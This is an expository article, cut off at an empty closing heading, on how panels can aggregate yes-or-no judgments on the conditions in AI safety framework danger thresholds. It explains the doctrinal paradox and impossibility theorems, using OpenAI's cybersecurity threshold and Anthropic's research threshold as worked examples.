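# Aggregating yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold

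## What a panel is asked when it rules on a danger threshold

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to linked questions into group answers. Courts and medical panels have long faced this problem when each member judges several separate points and the group must issue one overall finding that depends logically on them. The same problem now arises with AI because developers and some regulators have written down which abilities would make a model dangerous, and people must then rule on whether a particular model has them.

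### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that describes dangerous abilities and sets out what follows when a model has one. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December. The original Anthropic policy paired each level of capability with required mitigations, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the base (OpenAI, 2026).

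*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, compares several ways to set a danger threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model. This is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold caps the estimated probability and size of the harm, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. However, AI lacks aviation's long record of failures to estimate from. Most developers have therefore settled on the capability threshold, a written description of a dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards once somebody judges a model to have it. The Forum concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, and it lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold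 among the open questions.

An official determination of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold has to be categorical because a duty to hold back a release either applies or does not, even though ability and test scores vary by degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, attaches such duties to two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset marks, the reviewers may conclude that it is below both levels and recommend no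 further action.

In practice, a determination can also fall between yes and no. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. That looks a lot like a provisional yes. It still answers a yes-or-no question, but the burden of proof is reversed because the question is whether the company can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

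### The Critical cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good running example because it is short and its logical structure is clear. A model can cross it in either of two ways.

On the exploit route, the model must be able to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". It must do this "without human intervention", and against "many" critical systems that are in real use and hardened. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with special protection.

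On the strategy route, the model can devise "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out itself, given only a high-level goal.

The word "OR", in capitals, separates the routes. OpenAI used nearly the same text on September 1, 2026, when it found that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the threshold. The restatement in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) drops the phrase "tool-augmented", though the accompanying explanation still assumes that the model has "the right tools and access". The wording may change again, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

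A panelist who wants to apply this text carefully can break it into five questions:

- **A.** Can the model find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working exploits?
- **B.** Does this ability extend to many hardened, critical, real-world systems?
- **C.** Does the model do its exploit work without human intervention?
- **D.** Can the model devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish?
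- **E.** Does it need no more than a high-level goal to mount an attack?

Each of these is a condition, or premise: a separate yes-or-no question on which the outcome depends. The outcome itself is the verdict, or conclusion, the yes-or-no answer to whether the model has crossed the threshold. With V for the verdict, the threshold has the form

V if and only if (A and B and C) or (D and E).

A model crosses a conjunctive threshold only if all the conditions hold, and a disjunctive threshold if at least one does. Adding a condition therefore makes a conjunctive threshold harder to cross and a disjunctive one easier. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is roughly conjunctive: the model's help must be meaningful, go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, reach people with only basic training, and enable them to create a known threat. The cybersecurity example mixes the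 two types, because a model can cross the threshold by either route but must meet every condition on that route. OpenAI's other two Critical thresholds, for biology and for AI self-improvement, also join two routes with an "or".

The formula simplifies the text in a few places. OpenAI's sentence describes a single feat with several properties, so A, B and C must all concern the same work. A model that breaks hardened systems with an engineer's help, and poorly protected ones alone, has not done what the exploit route describes. The division into five questions is also a choice. One could split "identify" from "develop", or make "of all severity levels" a separate question. "If and only if" is slightly stronger than OpenAI's "if either", although it is the natural way to read a definition. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity cannot be read that way. It covers models that remove bottlenecks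 to large-scale cyber operations, "including" by two listed means, so a model could presumably cross it by an unlisted means.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's equivalent for AI research has a similar skeleton and very different contents. The text here is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its newest version on December 2. The company considers the threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and for that two things must both be true:

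- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

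This has the form "F or (G and H)". Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because it means fitting two years of progress into one, and yearly gains multiply. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

OpenAI's conditions concern what one model can do. G and H concern the pace of a whole line of research and the reasons for it, so no test of a single model could settle them. Both also allow for uncertainty. A panelist can accept H even if they think new computing power probably explains the speed-up, because H requires only that the other explanation be plausible. The word "expects" similarly allows for uncertainty in G. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ruled in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected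 from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The consequences are less strict than at OpenAI. Anthropic lists what the whole industry should do at this threshold, but declines to commit to that list unconditionally. Crossing the threshold does create some duties for Anthropic, including getting an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and that the company has significantly redacted.

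### Facts, conditions and verdicts

Suppose testers have a model attack ten hardened systems. It breaks into six of them through flaws that seem new, and an engineer restarts it twice after crashes. Two panelists read the test report and reach different verdicts, and the disagreement behind those verdicts could be about any of several things.

They may differ over the facts. One of them suspects that the model's training data already described two of the flaws, in which case the model recalled them rather than discovering them. More testing could settle this.

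Panel members may accept all the facts and still differ over whether the model meets a condition. They may disagree, for example, about whether six systems are "many", or whether restarting a crashed program counts as human intervention. No experiment will settle such disputes, because they are about what the words cover. They are common enough that Anthropic has rewritten its research threshold to deal with them. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and that the company meant the former. The two can differ, since twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. In July the company decided that a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not count if the overall pace of progress was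 flat or slowing for other reasons. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Finally, two panelists may agree on every condition and still differ on the verdict. If the formula is the whole definition, one of them has made a mistake, perhaps by reading the "or" as an "and". But OpenAI's framework describes a determination as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, and a panelist could take that as permission to depart from the formula. Another might vote no because the existing safeguards seem good enough, but that is a separate question, which OpenAI's reviewers take up after they have settled the model's level of capability.

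### Why the vote is yes or no

Few careful panelists are certain of their answers, and many would rather say "about 70 percent". The argument for a yes-or-no vote is that the resulting duty either applies or doesn't, so somebody has to turn the percentages into a yes or a no, and a vote does this in the open. Voting also means the panel doesn't have to produce trustworthy probabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum considers very hard for AI risks at present. But a vote loses a good deal of information. A panelist who is 51 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure cast the same vote, and the vote doesn't show how much confidence each required before saying yes. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on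 assessments more subjective than it would like. A bare no would have left out those reservations. Rounding each answer separately can also make one panelist's answers inconsistent. Suppose a panelist thinks A, B and C are independent and each 70 percent likely. Yes is the sensible answer to each, but the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the sensible answer to whether the exploit route is open is no.

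### Judgment sets, profiles and agendas

Theorists of judgment aggregation usually set that last difficulty aside. They call one panelist's answers to all the questions, both the conditions and the verdict, a judgment set, and they assume that each set is complete and consistent. A set is complete if it answers every question, and consistent if its verdict is the one the formula gives for that panelist's answers on the conditions. Real panelists may not always meet this standard, but assuming they do rules out individual inconsistency as the cause of any contradiction in the group's answers.

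The agenda is the set of linked questions put to the panel. For the cybersecurity threshold, it could be all six questions, A to E and V, or just three: whether the exploit route is open, whether the strategy route is open, and V. Under the six-question agenda, a panelist can answer the five conditions in 32 ways, each of which determines the verdict. Eleven of these give a yes. A, B and C all hold in four of them, D and E both hold in eight, and the one where all five hold is in both groups.

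A profile is the list of all the panelists' judgment sets. Even three panelists can produce 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768, different profiles. Here is an invented one:

| | A: unknown flaws | B: many hardened systems | C: no human help | D: novel attacks, start to finish | E: only a goal needed | V: crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| Panelist 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
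| Panelist 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | **no** |

All three judgment sets are complete and consistent. Panelists 1 and 2 agree that the model has crossed the threshold, but each rejects the other's reason. Panelist 1 relies on the exploit route, which Panelist 2 rejects because of B. Panelist 2 relies on the strategy route, which Panelist 1 rejects because of D. Panelist 3 shares both objections and votes no.

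## How majority votes on the conditions and on the verdict come apart

Counted condition by condition, the votes in that last profile accept A, C and E unanimously and reject B and D by two to one. The exploit route requires B and the strategy route requires D, so by the panel's majority answers on the conditions, the model has not crossed the threshold. Yet two of the three panelists voted that it has, and no panelist made a logical error.

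### The three-member case

The simplest version of this conflict has two conditions. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if and only if p and q both hold. For example, p could be that the model can carry out novel attacks from start to finish, and q that it needs only a high-level goal to do so. One panelist accepts both conditions, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q.

| | p | q | V: p and q |
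|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Panelist 2 | yes | no | **no** |
| Panelist 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | **no, 1–2** |

Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on p and on q and derives the verdict from the results. Both conditions pass, so the panel concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each panelist decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the panel takes a majority vote on that verdict alone. The majority concludes that it has not. A profile in which the two procedures give opposite verdicts is called a doctrinal paradox.

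This mismatch arises because different people make up the two majorities. Panelists 1 and 2 accept p, Panelists 1 and 3 accept q, and only Panelist 1 accepts both. With more conditions, the gap can be wider. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives a case with three conditions in which each of three people rejects a different one. Every condition passes 2–1, but all three people reject the verdict. Similarly, if each of five panelists rejects a different one of five conditions, every condition passes 4–1, but no panelist thinks the model has crossed the threshold.

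The same inconsistency can arise when experts give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's three estimates are consistent. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too. The average estimates of output per worker and number of workers imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion. A panel that took the median or average of its members' probabilities could have the same problem.

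### From appeal courts to expert panels

The modern discussion began with appeal courts. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager describe a criminal appeal in which the defendant argues that the confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected. Either fault would be enough to reverse the conviction. One judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, another accepts only the complaint about the jury, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, both complaints fail 2–1 and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager found that result unjust, but they also saw some merit in voting by issue, because judges who agree on their reasons are more likely to treat similar cases alike.

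Later accounts usually use a breach-of-contract case instead, as does *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004). A defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it, so the conditions are joined by "and" rather than by "or", as in the criminal appeal. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) credits the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser. In 1993, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither way of counting is always better, and that a court facing the conflict should choose its method deliberately.

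The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had already described something similar in the nineteenth century. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) quotes a 1952 paper by Georges Guilbaud, who saw that the problem could arise wherever logic links several questions: "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement".

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) extended the problem beyond courts. In his example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the sacrifice. Pettit called this a discursive dilemma, "discursive" because it can arise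 in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, with or without a legal doctrine, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. The group may adopt a conclusion that contradicts its stated reasons if it counts verdicts, or one that most members reject if it counts votes on the conditions.

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points to a second change that came with the new name. The problem went from a clash between two methods (the doctrinal paradox) to a contradiction inside a single set of answers (the discursive dilemma). A majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, everybody accepts that V holds if and only if p and q both do, and a majority rejects V. This version doesn't depend on which questions are conditions and which is the verdict. That made the problem easier to treat mathematically and led to List and Pettit's theorem that no voting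 rule meeting a short list of requirements can avoid the contradiction.

For a written danger threshold, the older description usually fits well enough, because the text specifies the conditions. Pettit's version is useful when panelists also disagree about the formula, because they can vote on it as one more question. Dietrich and List give such an example about the year 2050. One expert believes that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level, and that if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. Another accepts the forecast but not the link, and a third accepts the link but not the forecast. A majority accepts the forecast and a majority accepts the link, but a majority also denies that the ocean will be ice-free.

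### Which way the conflict runs

With a conjunctive threshold, the votes can conflict only when a majority accepts each condition but not the verdict. Since every judgment set is consistent, a panelist who accepts the verdict V also accepts both conditions, p and q. If more than half the panel accepts V, then more than half accepts each condition. So whenever the conclusion-based procedure gives "crossed", the premise-based procedure does too. The three-member case shows that the converse fails.

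Alabert and Farré state exactly when the two part ways. In a panel with an odd number n of members, let x accept both conditions, y only p and z only q. There is a conflict if and only if

x + y > n/2, x + z > n/2, and x < n/2.

Their example has seven members, with x = 3, y = 2 and z = 2. Each condition passes 5–2, but the verdict fails 3–4 because only three members accept both conditions.

The same reasoning gives a quick check for any number of conditions. Anyone who rejects the verdict must have rejected at least one condition, so the votes against the verdict cannot exceed the total votes against the individual conditions. If that total is less than half the panel, the two procedures must agree. The seven-member example has four votes against conditions, just enough for a majority against the verdict. If the panel had passed both conditions 6–1, there would have been only two such votes,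 and the procedures would have agreed.

With a disjunctive threshold the implication reverses. Suppose now that p or q alone is enough.

| | p | q | V: p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | no | **yes** |
| Panelist 2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Panelist 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Majority | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | **yes, 2–1** |

Under an "or" threshold, anyone who accepts either condition accepts the verdict, so a majority for even one condition implies a majority for the verdict. The conclusion-based procedure therefore gives "crossed" at least as often as the premise-based one. List gets the same result by considering the opposite verdict. A model stays below an "or" threshold if and only if p and q are both false, which is an "and" rule. Every result about "and" thresholds therefore also applies to "or" thresholds, with yes and no swapped.

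When the two procedures conflict, then, the form of the threshold settles which of them triggers the safeguards:

| Form of threshold | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | crossed | not crossed |
| p or q | not crossed | crossed |

If caution means imposing safeguards in doubtful cases, a cautious developer should vote on the conditions when crossing the threshold requires all of them, and on the verdict when any one is enough. The more cautious answer may still be wrong.

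Real thresholds can mix the two forms. OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold does, so the two votes can conflict in either direction. In the profile that opened this section, the vote on the conditions gives "not crossed" and the vote on the verdict gives "crossed". For the reverse, suppose all three panelists reject D. One accepts A, B and C, another rejects only B among these, and the third rejects only C. All three exploit conditions pass, so the premise-based procedure gives "crossed", although two of the three panelists disagree. Anthropic's research threshold, "F or (G and H)", also allows conflicts in both directions, so neither procedure is always the more cautious one for thresholds like these.

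As a compromise, a panel might vote separately on whether the exploit route is open and whether the strategy route is open. This is the least cautious of the three options. If a majority thinks the exploit route is open, then A, B and C each have a majority by the "and" argument, and V has one by the "or" argument. The same goes for the strategy route. A vote by route can therefore give "crossed" only when both of the other procedures do, and it gives "not crossed" in both of the profiles just described. The way a threshold is split into parts before the vote can thus decide the outcome.

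### How often small panels split

With two conditions, a panelist can hold one of four consistent judgment sets: both conditions, only p, only q, or neither. Three panelists can combine these in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. For an "and" threshold, the procedures conflict only if one panelist accepts both conditions, another only p, and the third only q, which can happen in six ways. If all four judgment sets are equally likely and the panelists judge independently, the chance of a conflict is 6 in 64, or about 9 percent.

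The chance of a conflict rises toward one quarter as the panel grows. When the four sets are equally likely, each panelist is as likely to accept a condition as to reject it, so both conditions get a majority a quarter of the time. Only one panelist in four is expected to accept the verdict, and in a large panel that group almost never becomes a majority, so nearly every case in which both conditions pass is a conflict. In a panel of three, a majority for the verdict still arises by chance fairly often. Both conditions pass in 16 of the 64 profiles, and the verdict also passes in ten of those, leaving six conflicts.

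For the cybersecurity threshold, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures disagree in 5,418 of the 32,768 possible three-member profiles, or about 17 percent. In 3,864 of these, only the vote on the conditions gives "crossed", and in the other 1,554, only the vote on the verdict does. In a very large panel, the share of profiles where they disagree would approach 11 in 32, or about 34 percent.

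Real panels don't answer at random. List calculated what happens to an "and" threshold when some judgment sets are more likely than others, and the table below shows some of the results. The first column gives the percentage chances that a panelist accepts both conditions, only p, only q, and neither.

| Chances for each panelist | 3 members | 11 | 51 | 201 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
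| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 31% | 37% | 54% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 23% | 19% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 30% | 24% | 8% | under 1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 62% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% |

The left-hand columns matter most for danger thresholds, since a determination is unlikely to have hundreds of voters. If three panelists judge independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that their majority votes on the conditions and on the verdict conflict is at most 2 in 9, or about 22 percent. It reaches that limit only if nobody ever rejects both conditions. With eleven panelists, the chance can be much higher. In the last row, nearly every panelist accepts part of the case for danger, but most reject one condition, and they differ on which one. That seems plausible for a threshold with several demanding conditions.

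### What happens as the panel grows

The right-hand columns of the table diverge because of the law of large numbers. As a panel grows, the share of members who hold each judgment set settles close to its probability. List proves that the chance of a conflict therefore approaches 1 if a member is more than 50 percent likely to accept each condition but less than 50 percent likely to accept the verdict. It approaches 0 if either condition has less than a 50 percent chance of acceptance or the verdict has more. A shift of one percentage point can move a panel from one group to the other, as the second and third rows show, though the difference is noticeable only when such a panel has many members.

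List also applies this to panelists who are right more often than not about each condition. Suppose p and q are both true, and each panelist recognizes each of them with a probability of 0.6, independently. In a large panel, most panelists will accept p and most will accept q, but the chance that a given panelist accepts both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so both conditions pass and the verdict fails. The same happens for any probability between 0.5 and the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Above 0.71, each panelist is more likely than not to accept both conditions, and the conflict becomes less likely as the panel grows.

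With k conditions, all of them true, the upper limit becomes 0.5^(1/k), the kth root of one half. It is about 0.79 for three conditions, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. A long list of conditions may make a threshold more precise, but it also makes conflict likely even among quite reliable panelists.

These results depend on which conditions the model actually meets. If even one condition of an "and" threshold is false, and panelists are right about each condition more than half the time, a large panel will usually reject both that condition and the verdict, so the two votes will rarely conflict. For an "or" threshold, conflict is rare if even one condition is true. It becomes nearly certain when both conditions are false and panelists are right about each with a probability between 0.5 and 0.71, because most of them will then wrongly accept at least one. How often the two procedures differ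 does not show which is more often correct.

The effect is again modest for small panels. If three panelists each accept p and q independently, with the same probability for both, the chance of a conflict is highest when that probability is two thirds, at about 13 percent.

The most doubtful assumption is that a panelist's answers on p and q are independent. List warns that strong dependence between the two drastically reduces the chance of a conflict. If every panelist is either right about both or wrong about both, no conflict can occur. Suppose three panelists each accept p with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.6. If the answers are independent, the chance of a conflict is about 12 percent. If each panelist instead accepts both with probability 0.55, neither with 0.35, p alone with 0.05 and q alone with 0.05, the chance drops below 1 percent. People who assess AI models may well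 have a general leaning toward alarm or reassurance that affects all their answers, in which case the figures that assume independence are too high. But if a threshold's conditions call for different expertise, such as finding software flaws and running a whole attack, the dependence would be weaker and conflicts more likely.

### Smoothed analysis

List's model also gives every panelist the same probabilities, which is unrealistic for a panel that deliberately includes different specialists. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) drops that assumption. An imaginary adversary assigns each panelist a probability distribution over judgment sets, chosen from an allowed set of distributions. The adversary can give everyone the same distribution or split the panel into camps. Each panelist's answers are then drawn independently from the assigned distribution. Liu and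 Xia ask how likely a conflict is when the adversary tries to cause one and when it tries to prevent one. This is called smoothed analysis because the random draws soften the worst case.

The result covers any number of conditions, any formula linking them to the verdict, and any quota rule, which is a rule that accepts an answer when at least a fixed number or share of panelists accept it. It requires that every judgment set have at least some minimum chance under every allowed distribution, so no panelist's answers are ever certain in advance. Liu and Xia prove that both the highest and the lowest chance of conflict must then behave in one of four ways as the panel grows:

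- it is exactly zero
- it shrinks exponentially
- it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the panel's size
- it stays above some fixed level.

The square-root pattern occurs only if the verdict depends on a single condition. If it depends on two or more, and the panel is large enough for a conflict to be possible, the chance of a conflict either falls quickly toward zero as the panel grows or never goes away. Liu and Xia give an example of each for an "and" threshold decided by majority. The chance falls toward zero if every panelist has a 64 or 70 percent chance of accepting both conditions, with the remaining probability split evenly over the other three judgment sets. It persists, whatever the adversary does, if each panelist has either equal chances for all four sets or a 4 percent chance of rejecting both conditions and a 32 percent chance for each other set. The theorem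 also settles the equal-chances case for formulas in general, which List had left open.

This is more general than List's work, but it does not make the figures for small panels any more certain, because a growth rate does not show whether a panel of five faces a risk of 2 percent or 20 percent. It also assumes that the noise is independent from one panelist to the next, which would no longer hold if one member persuaded another during discussion.

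### Evidence from real votes

Observed frequencies would be better than any of these models, but Liu and Xia note that data are scarce because decisions in the classic settings, such as courts, are rare, private and high-stakes. The same is usually true of danger determinations.

List cites one large vote, from 1990, in which Californians accepted two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third. According to a study of the ballots, fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. The voters weren't asked for an overall verdict, so this was not a doctrinal paradox. But it shows that the majorities on linked questions can consist of very different people, which is required for a conflict between the votes on the conditions and the vote on the verdict. List also compares the problem with Condorcet's older voting paradox, in which a majority prefers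 one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If voters are only slightly better than chance at picking the best option, such cycles become extremely rare in large electorates. But when a threshold requires several conditions and all of them hold, being only slightly better than chance makes a conflict between conditions and verdict almost certain.

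## Why no simple voting rule removes the conflict

Majority voting on every question can leave a panel with contradictory answers, and requiring two thirds or unanimity instead does not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, identified several features that make majority voting attractive and proved that any rule with all of them must fail for some combination of panel members' verdicts.

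### The requirements

The rule must accept any combination of answers, however much the panelists disagree, as long as each panelist's own answers are complete and consistent. Theorists call this universal domain. The answers it produces for the panel must also be complete and consistent. The rule must also satisfy anonymity, which means that panelists count equally, so swapping two panelists' full sets of answers doesn't change the result.

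The remaining requirement is systematicity: the panel's answer to each question may depend only on the votes on that question, and the same pattern of votes must produce the same result whatever the question is. In the theorem, "crossed" and "not crossed" are separate statements, each of which a panelist can accept or reject, so a systematic rule can't favor one over the other. For example, a rule that a panel of five answers "yes" if at least four members vote yes, and "no" otherwise, isn't systematic, because a "yes" needs four votes and a "no" needs only two.

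### The proof

Take a threshold that a model crosses if and only if p and q both hold, and a panel with an odd number n of members, at least three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the panel's decision on a statement depends only on how many members accept it. Statements with equal support therefore stand or fall together. Now suppose the panel divides like this:

| Number of panelists | p | q | "Not crossed" |
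|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | accept | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | accept |
| (n − 3)/2 | reject | reject | accept |
| **Total who accept** | **(n + 1)/2** | **(n + 1)/2** | **(n + 1)/2** |

On a panel of five, two members accept both conditions, p and q. One accepts only p, one accepts only q, and one accepts neither, so each condition has three supporters.

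Since the three statements have equal support, the panel must accept all of them or reject all of them, and either choice leads to a contradiction. If it accepts them, it holds that both conditions are met and that the model has not crossed the threshold. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold that the model has crossed the threshold while denying that either condition is met.

On a panel with an even number of members, a tie is enough to produce the conflict. If half the members accept both conditions and the other half reject at least one, "crossed" and "not crossed" have equal support. The panel must then either accept both claims, which is inconsistent, or reject both, which leaves it without a verdict. Ties aren't the underlying cause, though, because the conflict also arises on odd-sized panels, where there is no tie.

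The proof does not assume majority rule, so it also applies to rules that require two thirds or unanimity, and even to rules that let a minority prevail.

### When majority voting is safe

Later work identified the agendas on which majority voting can give inconsistent answers. A minimal contradiction is a set of answers that can't all be true together but becomes consistent if any one is removed. The answers "p", "q" and "not crossed" form one, because any two are compatible but all three are not. For an odd panel, majority voting on every question is always consistent if and only if every minimal contradiction on the agenda contains exactly two answers. List's *Judgment aggregation: a short introduction* (2008) credits this result to Franz Dietrich and List, and to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe.

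If every panelist is consistent, a majority vote cannot accept two incompatible answers, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have accepted both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so a majority vote can accept every answer in any minimal contradiction of three or more answers. This happens when each third of the panel rejects a different one of three answers in the set and accepts all the others. Each panelist is then consistent, but every answer has the support of at least two-thirds of the panel.

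A panel can safely vote on some agendas about AI models. For example, it might rule on two levels of the same ability, where any model at the higher level is also at the lower one. This agenda is safe because its only minimal contradiction, "at the higher level, but not at the lower", has just two answers. But when a verdict depends on two conditions joined by "and" or "or", the agenda contains a minimal contradiction of three answers.

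### Vetoes and dictators

Systematicity is a strong requirement, but it can be weakened by dropping its second half. The remaining half, independence, requires the panel's answer to each question to depend only on the votes on that question, but it allows different rules for different questions. For example, a panel could require a simple majority on p and unanimity on q.

*The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin 2012) presents the general theorem, to which Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, Nehring and Puppe, and Dietrich and List all contributed. The theorem keeps universal domain, complete and consistent group answers, and independence, and adds that the panel must adopt any answer its members give unanimously. For some agendas, the only rule that meets these requirements is a dictatorship, in which the panel always copies one fixed member's answers.

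The most important feature of an agenda is how its answers force one another. Accepting p forces "crossed" if q is also accepted, and rejecting p forces "not crossed" whether or not q is accepted. An agenda is path-connected if chains of such steps lead from every answer to every other.

A group's power over one answer extends to others along these chains. Suppose a group of panelists can get p accepted even when everyone else rejects it. If the whole panel accepts q but only this group accepts p, the panel accepts both conditions and so must say "crossed", although only the group voted for that verdict. By independence, the group can then get "crossed" accepted whenever only its members vote for it. If chains link all the answers, the same groups win on every question.

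It now follows that one panel member must be a dictator. If one winning group accepts p and another accepts q, the panel must say "crossed", but only the people in both groups support that verdict. The overlap of two winning groups is therefore also a winning group. When the panel is split into two groups, exactly one of them wins, since otherwise the panel would give contradictory answers or none. Now suppose the smallest winning group has two or more members. If one of them can win alone, that person is a smaller winning group. If not, everybody else on the panel forms a winning group, and its overlap with the original group is a smaller winning group. Either way the original group was not the smallest, so the smallest winning group must be a single person. Grossi's *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation* presents this argument as the general pattern behind such theorems.

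A plain "p and q" agenda avoids this because none of its chains leads from a "no" to a "yes". The groups that can force a "yes" may therefore differ from those that can force a "no". This allows rules with vetoes, called oligarchies, in which the panel answers "yes" to a question if every member of some fixed group does, and "no" otherwise. Such a rule is consistent because every member of the group accepts the verdict exactly when every member accepts both p and q. As Nehama (2010) explains in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, these are the only consistent and independent rules for this agenda, apart from rules that give some question the same answer whatever the votes.

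An oligarchy can include the entire panel, so it can treat all members equally. But it is a drastic rule for a danger threshold. If the threshold is "p and q", one member who doubts either condition can prevent the safeguards from applying. If it is "p or q", one member who believes either condition is met can trigger them.

Thresholds that mix "and" with "or" don't allow even this. Anthropic's research threshold has the form "F or (G and H)", and the following loop passes through every possible answer, with V for "crossed":

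not F → G (given V) → not H (given not V) → F (given V) → V → H (given not F) → not G (given not V) → not V (given not F) → not F

The crucial step is from "not F" to G. Anyone who thinks the model has crossed the threshold, but not through F, must accept G. This threshold also meets the theorem's second, more technical condition, so only a dictatorship satisfies all the requirements. The same test gives the same result for OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, which has five conditions.

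Putting the formula "liable if and only if p and q" to a vote can also turn a plain "p and q" agenda into one that forces a dictatorship. Mongin shows this for the breach-of-contract case, but thinks the result depends on a poor translation of legal reasoning into logic. A judge might reject the formula because a third condition, s, is also necessary. If s holds too, the judge can sensibly accept p, q and liability while rejecting the formula. Classical logic counts this as a contradiction. Under a logic that treats "if and only if" more naturally, the agenda no longer forces a dictatorship.

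These theorems show that every other rule fails for at least one profile, but that profile might be very rare. Nehama therefore asked whether a rule could do better if it were allowed to break the requirements occasionally. For "p and q", a rule that violates consistency and independence rarely enough must still be close to an oligarchy or nearly always reject one of the conditions. With eleven panelists and a rule that differs from every oligarchy in at least a tenth of profiles, however, this result applies only if the failure rate is below one in a million times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Unless that constant is large, a rule that fails once in ten thousand profiles could still exist. The calculation also treats all consistent judgment sets as equally likely, which Nehama calls "certainly unrealistic".

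### What a panel can give up

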